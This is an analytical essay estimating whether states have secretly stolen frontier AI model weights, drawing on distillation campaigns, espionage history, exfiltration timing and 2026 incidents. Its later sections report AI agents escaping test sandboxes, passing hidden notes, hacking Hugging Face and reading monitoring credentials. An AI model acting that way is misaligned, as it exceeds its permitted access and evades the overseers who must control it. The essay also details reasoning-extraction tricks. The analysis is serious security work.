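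The largest numbers come from Anthropic's September report, in which the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported an earlier Anthropic count of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't simply be added together.

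The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek had allegedly passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the internal record that a model keeps while working through a task. OpenAI sends this record to the user's software in encrypted form. One method was to take the encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to decrypt it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25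 July, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI did not say how many of the requests worked. The operators did not break any encryption or get into any database.

OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but was not sure that all the operators were working together. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. China has rejected the broader American accusations and calls distillation a common practice in the industry. The practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

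Distillation is attractive because a follower who trains on a finished model's answers gets much of the benefit of the developer's work without repeating most of it. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes that work as repeated rounds of improvement, each starting from a stronger model than the last.

### Were the weights out of reach?

The campaigns are some evidence that the companies behind them did not have the weights of the models they were copying. Anyone who holds a model's weights can read its reasoning directly, without fake accounts or tricks. In one case that Anthropic described, a laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and the vast majority failed. Alibaba was after the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and it would have had little reason to go to so much trouble if it already had both models' weights.

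A state that had stolen the weights might keep them from its own companies, since every additional user makes a leak more likely. Even with the weights, a company short of chips might prefer to have Anthropic's servers generate 151 million replies.

The distillation campaigns are much weaker evidence that the weights were beyond a state's reach. Companies would turn to distillation if theft were impossible, but also if it were only slower or riskier. xAI trained on OpenAI's output, for example, and this can be explained without assuming anything about OpenAI's defences. Distillation is about equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The six companies in the advisory want commercial models, so their needs also differ from those of an intelligence service that wants to work unobserved.

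Distillation lowers *a* for models that are on sale, because it gives China's developers much of what they want without a break-in. Mahmood himself calls it China's easiest path to free-riding on American AI. But distillation doesn't work on a model that outsiders cannot query. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. A state that wanted either model would need to obtain the weights or gain unauthorised access, as some outsiders did with Mythos Preview.

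Distillation may also become less effective. According to Help Net Security, the three agencies advise developers to alter the answers they give suspected distillers, or to switch them to weaker models without telling them. If these measures work, stealing weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

### Evidence and assertion

Mahmood made the bluntest statement about weights at the April hearing, saying that Americans were "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, as the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats recorded. His statement is about how likely an attempt would be to succeed, and it agrees with the informal estimates that put most developers at SL2 or SL3. It does not address whether China has decided to try.

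Mahmood went further in his written testimony, where he wrote that insiders believe nation-state adversaries regularly steal the weights of frontier models. If they are right, *a* is close to 1 and no thefts are publicly known only because they are kept secret. But Mahmood was relaying what unnamed people believe, according to a 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI, and he names no model and no theft. His claim therefore justifies only a somewhat higher estimate of *a*.

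When the podcast's host, Patrick Bet-David, asked Coxon how sure he was that Chinese spies were already inside the companies, he answered 90%, according to Antena 3. Coxon worked at both companies, but his job was training models, not catching spies. Even if he is right, the spies may have neither access to the weights nor orders to take them. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the remarks irresponsible. That doesn't show that the claim is false, but it has some force as an objection to making the claim in public, because researchers from China make up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, and an accusation without names puts all of them under suspicion.

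Documented cases are a better basis for an estimate. According to Mahmood's testimony, Linwei Ding's thefts from Google followed an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers, and the jury convicted him of economic espionage as well as theft of trade secrets. Mahmood also cites a 2024 OpenAI report that a Chinese espionage group had sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. Russia is interested in the technology too. The Russian group in Anthropic's report stole a drone vision system's complete software development kit and spent several days working out how the product was built.

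These cases show that states use hackers to take valuable software from companies, and that Chinese espionage has reached American AI developers. However, the targets were chip designs, email accounts and drone software, and none of the cases is a known attempt to steal the weights of a frontier model.

### A range for *a*

Nobody can measure *a* from public information, so any figure is a judgement. RAND's estimate of what states can do is a reason to put it fairly high. If each leading cyber power can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, it could have run more than 400 in four years, and only one of them needs to have targeted weights for that state to have tried. Such an operation costs up to $10 million, far less than training a frontier model. The reasons to put *a* lower are that states have cheaper substitutes, a stolen copy is useful only for a short time, and states can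 choose to wait.

A sceptic might give a 40% chance that China has made at least one serious attempt and a 10% chance that Russia has. If the two are independent and no other state is counted, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46%. Someone who gives more weight to unreleased models and to the insiders' belief might say 85% and 30%, which gives 1 − 0.15 × 0.7 = 90%. A defensible range for *a* is therefore about 0.5 to 0.9. A much lower estimate would imply that several capable services had all ignored a valuable target for years, while a higher one should rest on direct evidence of an attempt to steal weights.

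The range applies to an attempt by any state on any frontier developer. It should be lower for a particular company, especially one that has never had the best model.

Uncertainty about *a* matters more when a larger share of thefts becomes public. With the other inputs kept as in the earlier example, if only one theft in five becomes public, raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the probability that developers can resist states from 21% to 22%. If nine in ten become public, the same change raises it from 29% to 47%.

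## Would a state keep a theft secret, and would the secret hold?

A state that had copied a frontier model's weights would usually gain more by hiding the theft than by revealing it. The secret can still get out from the thief's side, through leaks, defectors, intercepted messages or careless hackers. That possibility contributes to *d*, the chance that a successful theft would be publicly known by now. *d* also depends on the developer, its government and what the thief does with the model.

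### What a state gains from silence

A developer that learns of an intrusion will try to shut the intruder out. Since a stolen model goes out of date quickly, the thief probably wants the next one too, and exposure could end its access to that developer and perhaps to other targets. Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), a podcast interview with the RAND study's lead author, describes a Russian operation that began in 2019. The hackers hid a backdoor in SolarWinds software updates that gave them a way into 18,000 organisations, then installed malware at more than 200 of them. They went undetected for about 14 months. After a security company, which Nevo thinks was FireEye, noticed suspicious activity, investigators knew which files and traffic to look for and began finding the intruders in many other places.

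Exposure can also ruin a method. Hackers often rely on exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw and stop working once the software's maker repairs it. SecurityWeek reported that a single Windows repair disabled both an NSA exploit and a Chinese copy of it. AI may help hackers recover from some kinds of exposure. According to The Straits Times, the Russian group in Anthropic's September report used AI to build a system that detected when security software had flagged the group's malware and rewrote the code until it escaped detection again. But rewriting malware does not restore access through a flaw that has been repaired or an employee who has been dismissed.

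A victim that doesn't know about a theft also carries on as before. When the Dutch chipmaker NXP discovered that hackers had been in its network, it warned its suppliers, monitored the network more closely and made it harder for staff to download or copy data, the Dutch technology magazine Computable reports. The CIA shut down some intelligence operations after WikiLeaks published documents about its hacking tools in 2017, according to *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2020). A developer that knew a foreign intelligence service had its model could use its own copy to look for the software flaws the service was likely to find, and have them fixed first.

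Finally, a state that stays silent avoids accusations, sanctions and criminal charges against its hackers. In their September advisory, American agencies publicly named six Chinese companies for distillation alone. But states often put up with this kind of publicity. Nevo said that when Russia and China run routine operations, such as stealing commercial secrets, "it's not that terrible if they get caught". A state therefore has good reason not to announce a theft, but it may not take every precaution to hide one.

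### Why criminals are a poor guide

Ransomware gangs steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victim pays. The threat works only if victims believe it, so the gangs need publicity, and many of their thefts become known. Leakers want other people to have the files. In 2024, for example, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model by uploading it anonymously to Hugging Face, a public website for AI models.

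If criminals had stolen a frontier model's weights, one might expect a ransom demand, an offer for sale or a public copy. Their absence is only modest evidence that developers can keep criminals out, because a developer could pay a ransom quietly. It is weaker evidence that they can keep out states, which have better hackers than criminal gangs do and don't need to publish what they take.

### When a state would reveal a theft

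States sometimes publish what they steal, usually to harm the victim. A likely example is the Shadow Brokers, a group that *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014* (Schneier, 2021) describes as Russian hackers who were probably affiliated with the government. In August 2016 the group invited the public to bid for hacking tools taken from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for what is probably a unit of the NSA. Over the following months it released more and more of the tools for free. Other hackers used them in some of the largest cyberattacks in history, including WannaCry, which did hundreds of millions of dollars of damage.

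A state could also publish the weights it stole. This would end the developer's exclusive control of its model, which might appeal to a government that has few chips and wants to hurt the American AI industry. But it would also give the model to the state's other rivals, so a state that hoped to gain an advantage from the model would be unlikely to publish it. If the weights were published anonymously, everyone would know that they had leaked, but it might never be confirmed that a state had stolen them. Years after the Shadow Brokers' releases, Schneier could still say only who was "probably" responsible.

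A state might also want its rival to know that it has the model, for example to convince the rival's government that the rival has lost its lead. It could show that government proof that it has the model in private, and the public would not hear about it.

In two other cases, a state might reveal a theft by accident. A government that wanted an economic benefit from the weights might pass them to its own AI companies. More engineers would then know about the theft, some would later change jobs, and the companies' products might resemble the stolen model. A government may also leave the hacking to private contractors, who may guard their files less carefully than an intelligence service does. In February 2024, an unknown person published internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for state agencies.

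### How earlier thefts came out

The six thefts below, all of valuable technical secrets, became public in different ways. A state was behind at least four of them. The delay runs from the theft, or from its start if it lasted for years, until the public knew about it.

| Theft | First discovery | Public knowledge | Delay | Route to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs gives the Soviet Union atomic secrets from Los Alamos, Second World War | After December 1946, from decrypted Soviet telegrams | Early 1950s | About 5 years | Arrest |
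| Theodore Hall does the same, 1944 | 1950, from decrypted Soviet telegrams | 1995 | 51 years | Government releases the telegrams |
| Chinese hackers copy an NSA exploit, by 2014 | By March 2017, when a victim catches the copy in use but does not recognise its origin | February 2021 | More than 6 years | Researchers compare the copy with the leaked original |
| Shadow Brokers obtain NSA tools, 2013 or later | Not publicly known | August 2016 | About 3 years or less | The group publishes them |
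| CIA employee takes hacking tools, spring 2016 | March 2017 | March 2017 | 1 year | WikiLeaks publishes documents about them |
| Chinese hackers take chip designs from NXP, late 2017 to early 2020 | January 2020 | November 2023 | About 6 years | Newspaper investigation |

The two thefts that ended in deliberate publication became known within about three years. The other four, in which the thieves kept quiet, took between 5 and 51 years to become known. These figures cover only thefts that became known, so the usual delay when thieves keep quiet is probably longer.

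#### Atomic espionage

American codebreakers uncovered Fuchs and Hall through a project later named Venona. The US Army had been collecting encrypted Soviet diplomatic messages since 1939, and in February 1943 it began a small, secret programme to read them, according to Benson's history of the project for the NSA. In December 1946 the codebreakers decrypted the first message that alarmed officials, which listed American scientists working on the atomic bomb. They read all or part of only about 3,000 of the many thousands of messages sent between 1940 and 1948, as *VENONA An Overview* explains. The project would not have exposed a spy whom the Soviets mentioned only in the other messages.

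The decrypts helped to expose both men, but the public learned about Hall more than 40 years after it learned about Fuchs. The telegram that named Hall, dated 12 November 1944, described him meeting a Soviet agent and handing over a report on the bomb project. By the time codebreakers read it in 1950, he had left Los Alamos and was doing academic research in Chicago (The Independent, *Obituary*). The US government kept Venona secret until July 1995, when it released the first translations (Benson and Warner, 1996, *Venona*). Hall then admitted what he had done (The MIT Press Reader, *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*). The US government had found out within six years of the theft, despite Soviet secrecy, but the public did not find out for another 45.

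The thief's side was still protecting its secrets decades later. In the early 1990s, clues in the memoirs of officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, suggested that there had been a fourth spy at Los Alamos. Live Science's *Identity of Fourth Soviet Spy Who Stole US Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that these clues turned out in 1995 to be Russian misinformation, meant to protect another agent who was still active. There had in fact been a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, but historians did not name him publicly until September 2019, more than 70 years after the war.

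#### The copied exploit

The theft of the NSA exploit became known only because of two unrelated events. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a report from the security company Check Point, traces how a Chinese group known as APT31 obtained the exploit's files and built its own version, which the report calls Jian. The group had a working copy by October 2014 and used it from at least 2015. A team at the defence company Lockheed Martin caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw it used in March 2017. At that point Jian looked like an ordinary Chinese exploit.

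Itkin and Cohen found the origin of Jian, the Chinese exploit, while profiling people who write exploits. Jian had fields for many details about the target's version of Windows but used only three of them, which suggested that the code came from a larger toolkit. They searched for other files containing Jian's distinctive table of settings for different Windows versions and found matches among the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers had released in April 2017. Jian was a copy of an NSA exploit from 2013 or earlier.

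The theft became public because the Shadow Brokers also stole the tool and published it. Otherwise, nobody outside the NSA and the thieves could have compared the copy with the original. The researchers might also have had nothing to examine if Lockheed Martin's team had missed the copy.

#### The CIA and NXP

The CIA did not know that its tools had been stolen until WikiLeaks announced that it had them. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had taken the data about a year earlier. The investigators still could not tell whether the loss was 180 gigabytes or as much as 34 terabytes. If the employee had given the data to a hostile state that did not publish it, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

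This is probably the closest parallel to a secret theft of weights, because the theft might have stayed secret if the recipient had not made it public. However, the parallel depends partly on the CIA's poor security. The agency did not monitor what users did on the network that held the tools, and users shared administrators' passwords. A developer with better monitoring would have a better chance of noticing a theft.

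NXP found its intruders because they had also broken into an airline. Computable reports that the security company Fox-IT was investigating a hack of Transavia in 2019 when it saw the hackers connecting to internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. By then they had been inside NXP for about two years. In its annual report for 2019, NXP mentioned a compromise of some of its systems but did not attribute it to a state, and said that it was still evaluating which data the intruders had reached. An investigation by the newspaper NRC later revealed to the public that Chinese hackers had taken chip designs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) dates that report to November 2023.

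### How far the cases carry over to weights

Few people would need to know about a theft of weights, which would make it easier to keep secret. Weights are one set of files, and once a state has them, a few engineers can run the model for an intelligence service. The analysts who use it don't need to know where it came from. RAND estimates that a standard operation by a leading cyber power involves about 100 people, but many of them could develop tools or maintain equipment without knowing what the operation had taken.

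Nevo illustrated the effect of numbers with a developer's own staff. If 50 employees can read the weights and each is 98% certain not to leak them, the chance that nobody does is 0.98^50, or about 37%. The same arithmetic applies to a thief's staff, although an intelligence service vets its people and can punish leakers severely. Suppose each person who knows about the theft has a 0.1% chance per year of causing it to become public. The number of people then makes a large difference:

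| People who know | Public within one year | Within three years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 30 | 3% | 9% | 26% |
| 300 | 26% | 59% | 95% |

The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that people act independently. Still, it shows why the secret would be harder to keep if the state ran the model for many users. A state could keep the theft secret within a unit of 30 people for years, but if it passed the weights to several companies and told their engineers the weights were stolen, it could expect the theft to become known.

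Small groups of specialists can keep technical secrets for a long time. Nevo gives the example of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking codes. Researchers at IBM found it around the mid-1970s and discussed it with the NSA. It stayed secret for more than a decade, until outsiders discovered it independently in the late 1980s, and IBM revealed its earlier knowledge only several years after that. This was a discovery rather than a theft, so the people involved had less to hide than thieves would.

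Stolen weights are also safer to use in secret than stolen hacking tools. APT31 had to run Jian, its copied exploit, on other people's computers, where a victim could capture it, and that is how it was exposed. A stolen model is unlikely to be exposed this way because it can stay on the thief's own machines. The thief's targets might see a well-written phishing email or unfamiliar malware, but neither contains the weights, and an investigator could not easily tell which model had produced them.

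A theft of weights could still be discovered the way the NXP hackers were, through the investigation of another break-in. A service capable of breaking into an AI developer will also be breaking into ministries, telephone companies and airlines, and a mistake in any of these operations could lead investigators to the developer. They might be able to prove only that there had been an intrusion, because establishing whether the weights were copied would depend on the developer's logs.

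American intelligence agencies could also learn of a theft from a defector, a recruited agent or an intercepted message. They have far better tools than the Venona codebreakers had, and they watch the states most likely to steal weights. But they would have a reason to protect their source, so the public might find out only decades later, as in Hall's case, or not at all.

A frontier model might be obsolete within a few years, after which a state that had stolen it would lose little by letting others have it. But admitting the theft could still expose a recruited employee or a method the state was using elsewhere. The Russian misinformation about Los Alamos protected an agent long after the stolen designs had lost their value.

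### A range for exposure by the thief's side

The following range is for the chance that a state's theft of weights becomes publicly known through the thief's side, whether by deliberate publication, leaks, defectors, foreign counter-espionage or mistakes in the thief's other operations. It excludes anything the developer notices for itself and clues in a rival's products.

| Time since the theft | Chance that the thief's side has exposed it |
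|---|---|
| One year | 1–5% |
| Three years | 3–15% |
| Ten years | 10–40% |

These figures assume a constant 1% to 5% chance of exposure each year. The low end fits a disciplined service that keeps the model to itself, and the high end fits one that uses contractors or shares the model with other agencies. The chance would be above 5% for a state that shared the weights widely with companies.

The historical cases give only a rough check. The four silent thefts in the table stayed hidden from the public for about 68 years in total, so the rate of exposure was about 6% a year. Hall's theft accounts for most of those years, and without it the rate is three exposures in 17 years, or about 18% a year. Both rates are too high, because they leave out thefts that are still secret, and nobody knows how many of those there are. If there were nine, each secret for ten years so far, adding them to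 the three thefts other than Hall's would lower the rate to three exposures in 107 years, or under 3% a year.

The range therefore has a weak basis. It rests on a handful of cases that were chosen because they are well documented, and none of them involved model weights. It would be hard to disprove an annual rate half or twice as high.

Even so, exposure from the thief's side probably adds little to *d*, because valuable frontier weights have existed for so short a time. If states had stolen weights at a steady pace over the past four years, and each theft had a 1% to 5% chance per year of being exposed from the thief's side, only about 2% to 10% of the thefts would be public by now. For *d* to reach the 0.2 in the first worked case, let alone the 0.9 in the second, developers would have to notice thefts and someone would have to disclose them, or a rival's products would have to reveal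 them.

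## Would the developer notice that its weights had been copied?

A thief would copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the developer wouldn't find a file missing. It could learn of the theft only from traces the thief left while reading or moving the weights, or from someone outside the company who knew about it.

To know that a state has stolen its weights, a developer has to find the intrusion, confirm that the weights were taken, and work out who took them. A company can stall at any of these steps. NXP, for example, found its intruders before it knew which data they had reached.

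### Where a copy could leave traces

The most direct trace would be in the storage system's access log, which records who or what opened a file, and when. But every server that runs the model has to load the weights, and researchers open them to test the model or train it further. The developer would therefore notice a theft in the log only if it knew which reads to expect and checked the others. Logs are usually kept for 90 days, so the record may be deleted before anyone looks at it.

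Copying weights out over a network also creates outgoing traffic. Such a large transfer would stand out on an engineer's laptop, which normally sends out little data, but would be harder to spot at a data centre that serves millions of users.

Employees' devices can hold evidence too, such as an unfamiliar program or a large file that doesn't belong there. Routers and other network equipment are harder to watch. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a Google report on a suspected Chinese espionage campaign, found that companies often have poor inventories of such equipment and leave it out of their central logs.

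Developers rent computing power from cloud providers, so copies of the weights may sit in several data centres, and the providers keep some of the records that might be evidence of a theft. If a thief copies the weights from a provider's data centre, the developer may depend on the provider to notice and report it.

A thief needs only one copy, so the weakest site matters more than the average one. Suppose five sites hold the weights, and the developer would notice 90% of thefts at four of them but only 20% at the fifth. The average chance of detection is 76%, but a thief who can choose the fifth site has only a 20% chance of being detected.

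### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Copying weights unnoticed is harder than copying a password or a short document because weights are so much larger. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time needed to transfer it out depends on the speed of the connection.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to move one terabyte |
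|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A model that uses two bytes per parameter would take twice as long.

Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights therefore gives a developer more time to find an intruder before the copy is complete. The developer still needs a separate way to detect the intruder. Stopping the copy partway helps because a model with many of its weights missing is unlikely to work properly.

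How much the extra time helps depends on how quickly the company finds intruders. The table below gives the chance that the company finds an intruder who has not yet copied out one terabyte, assuming that the risk of discovery is the same every day and that the copying itself sets off no alarm. It covers two cases. In the first, the company finds half of all intruders within 14 days, which was Mandiant's median for all intrusions in 2025. In the second, it finds half within 122 days, the median for espionage that year.

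| Speed of the outgoing connection | Half found within 14 days | Half found within 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 megabits per second | 37% | 5% |
| 1 megabit per second | 99% | 41% |

At a gigabit per second, the developer has almost no chance of interrupting the theft unless the transfer triggers an alarm. Even at 10 megabits per second, a company that takes months to find spies would usually discover the theft after it was over. The intruder also needs time to reach the weights before copying them, so the full chance of discovery is somewhat higher than these figures.

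A strict limit on how fast data can be sent out can protect a model even if nobody notices the intruder. At less than about 0.4 megabits per second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take more than seven months. By then, the stolen model might be no better than China's own, based on Mahmood's estimate of how far China lags.

A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the model's answers to customers. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so a service that produces a billion tokens a day sends out about 0.4 megabits per second on average. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day needs about 370 megabits per second, and at that speed a thief could send out a terabyte in six hours. A tight limit on all outgoing data is therefore practical for models with few users, including unreleased models, which a state may have the most reason to steal. It isn't practical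 for a popular model, so the developer has to control what kind of data leaves as well as how much.

Network limits protect much less against insiders. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so an employee who can physically reach the machines may not need the network. An administrator might have the authority to change the limits, or might be the person who reviews the alarms. Mandiant's cases suggest that hostile employees are hard to spot. In its 2025 investigations, the median time to discover North Korean IT workers who had taken jobs with foreign companies was 122 days, the same as for espionage.

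A limit also protects only the machines it covers. If the developer allows 10 megabits per second at its own site, but a partner keeps a copy behind an unmonitored gigabit connection, the thief can copy the weights from the partner in 2.2 hours rather than nine days.

### How long intruders stay hidden

No public dataset covers intrusions at frontier developers, so the best available figures are for companies in general. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the company investigated in 2025, across more than 16 industries. Some of its figures are about spies, while others mostly describe criminals.

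| Figure | Value | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time, all cases | 14 days | Mixed |
| Median dwell time, espionage | 122 days | Mainly states |
| First warning, all cases | 52% the victim itself, 34% an outsider, 14% the attacker | Mixed |
| First warning, ransomware | 41% the victim itself, 15% an outsider, 44% the attacker | Criminals |
| Average time undetected, BRICKSTORM intrusions | 393 days | Suspected Chinese espionage groups |

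In 2025, 41% of the groups Mandiant observed were financially motivated and 16% were espionage groups. The 14-day median dwell time is therefore weak evidence of how long state intruders go undetected. Kutscher observes that criminals often act fast, whereas espionage groups try to stay as long as they can. All the dwell times also exclude intruders whom nobody has found.

Perhaps four in ten victims of a quiet attacker first hear of the intrusion from someone else. This is a rough estimate from Mandiant's general figures, because it gives no separate ones on who first warns victims of espionage. Spies don't announce themselves, so we can leave out the cases in which the attacker told the victim. Outsiders gave the first warning in 34 of every 86 remaining cases, or about 40%. If we instead remove every ransomware case, assuming that only ransomware gangs announce themselves, the share is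 43%. Companies are getting better at finding intruders themselves, and did so in 43% of all cases in 2024 and 52% in 2025.

Outsiders may be less likely to warn a developer about stolen weights than to warn a company about other stolen data. They usually have to see evidence of the theft, such as the thief's connections to the victim's network in the NXP case. A state that used separate equipment for its most valuable target would leave less evidence for outsiders to see.

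The 393-day average comes from the BRICKSTORM campaign. From March 2025, Mandiant responded to intrusions at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies in the United States. Yoder and colleagues attributed them to UNC5221 and related groups, all with suspected links to China. Mandiant repeated the 393-day figure in its 2026 report. A few very long intrusions can raise a mean, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 122-day median. But it shows that a capable espionage group can stay inside American technology companies for more than a year.

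These intruders also sought material similar to an AI developer's secrets. In several cases they downloaded collections of source code, and they read the email of developers and system administrators. Sometimes the malware was no longer on the victim's live systems, and investigators found it only in backups. Old backups and logs can therefore let a company discover a theft long after the thief has gone, and without them it may never be able to prove what happened.

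A frontier developer should do better than the average company in these statistics, because it has more money for security and knows which files a spy would want most. But it would face more capable attackers than most of Mandiant's clients, and AI is shortening the time it has to react. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face within hours. A talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. A state with similar tools could copy the weights well before even an alert developer noticed the intrusion.

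### What AI developers noticed in 2026

The 2026 incidents at AI developers are more direct but less systematic evidence of how well these companies monitor their systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed one of the earliest. In most of the others, a developer's own AI agents got into someone else's systems.

| Event | Began | Developer knew | Became public |
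|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | By 21 April | 21 April, through Bloomberg |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | April | By 30 July | 30 July, through Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | By September | Confirmed in September |
| An OpenAI agent gets onto an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September |
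| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July, through Hugging Face; OpenAI revealed its own role on 21 July |
| The security company Cathedral breaks into Anthropic's business systems | By early October | Early October | 26 October, through the Washington Post |

#### Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped them. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its core systems were affected.

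That wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic learned of the access from outside. The users apparently made little effort to hide. They had used the model continuously for two weeks and still had access when the story broke, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if an online forum could get in, China already had too, but he offered no evidence. The forum users were curious about unreleased models and willing to show a journalist what they had found. If a spy had gained the same access, it might have taken much longer for anyone to examine the vendor's environment.

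#### Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to discover the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents accessing the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

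The monitoring tool worked, but the people who read the alert misjudged it. A developer could make the same mistake and not know that its weights had been stolen, even with a record of the intruder and an alert in its files.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the compromise to 11–13 July, while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, says the agents got in on 9 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, said he had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (Satter, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*).

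OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day. When it revealed its role on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Forlini reports that the company apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face's disclosure. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI found the activity on its own network but only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

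The events of 19 July are more encouraging, and closer to what a weight thief might do. Agents exploited a software flaw to take control of a machine that their test environment ran on. They eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. OpenAI noticed something wrong the same day. Its monitoring could therefore catch a fast, conspicuous intruder quickly, though not before the intruder had got deep into the company's systems. A state's hackers would have reason to be patient, unlike these agents, which were trying to solve a test.

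#### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Anthropic had gone through about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and identified four security tests in which a model had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

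The search shows that a developer with complete records and a reason to look can find events that no one stopped at the time, in this case events from April. It also shows how long a problem at a partner can go unnoticed, since more than three months passed between the earliest events and the announcement.

A search for a weight thief would be harder, because Anthropic keeps written records of what its models do, while a human intruder leaves only the scattered traces that the victim's equipment happens to store. The developer would also have to suspect something before it started searching, and a quiet theft might not raise suspicion.

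#### Researchers who broke in

Two groups of security researchers got into developers' systems from outside, as a thief would. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September that three people from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), they did it in July, in less than 72 hours and for under $3,000 in AI costs, and reached an internal code repository. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

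Cathedral, a company a few months old, took part in a programme through which Anthropic pays outsiders to look for flaws. Inc. Russia reports that Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then switched to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral's AI agents found routes to meeting transcripts, salary data and internal messages about advanced models in less than 12 hours. Anthropic says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers reached neither its code nor its weights.

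The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic has a reputation to protect and Cathedral sells security services to the US government. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and concluded that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

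If Anthropic's account is right, the case is modest evidence that its monitoring works. Anthropic noticed a skilled intruder without being told, in a part of the company that holds no weights and is probably less protected than the part that does. But it noticed only some of the activity, and the researchers had already read confidential material. A thief who could move a terabyte in 2.2 hours might finish before a company that reacted at the same speed cut off access.

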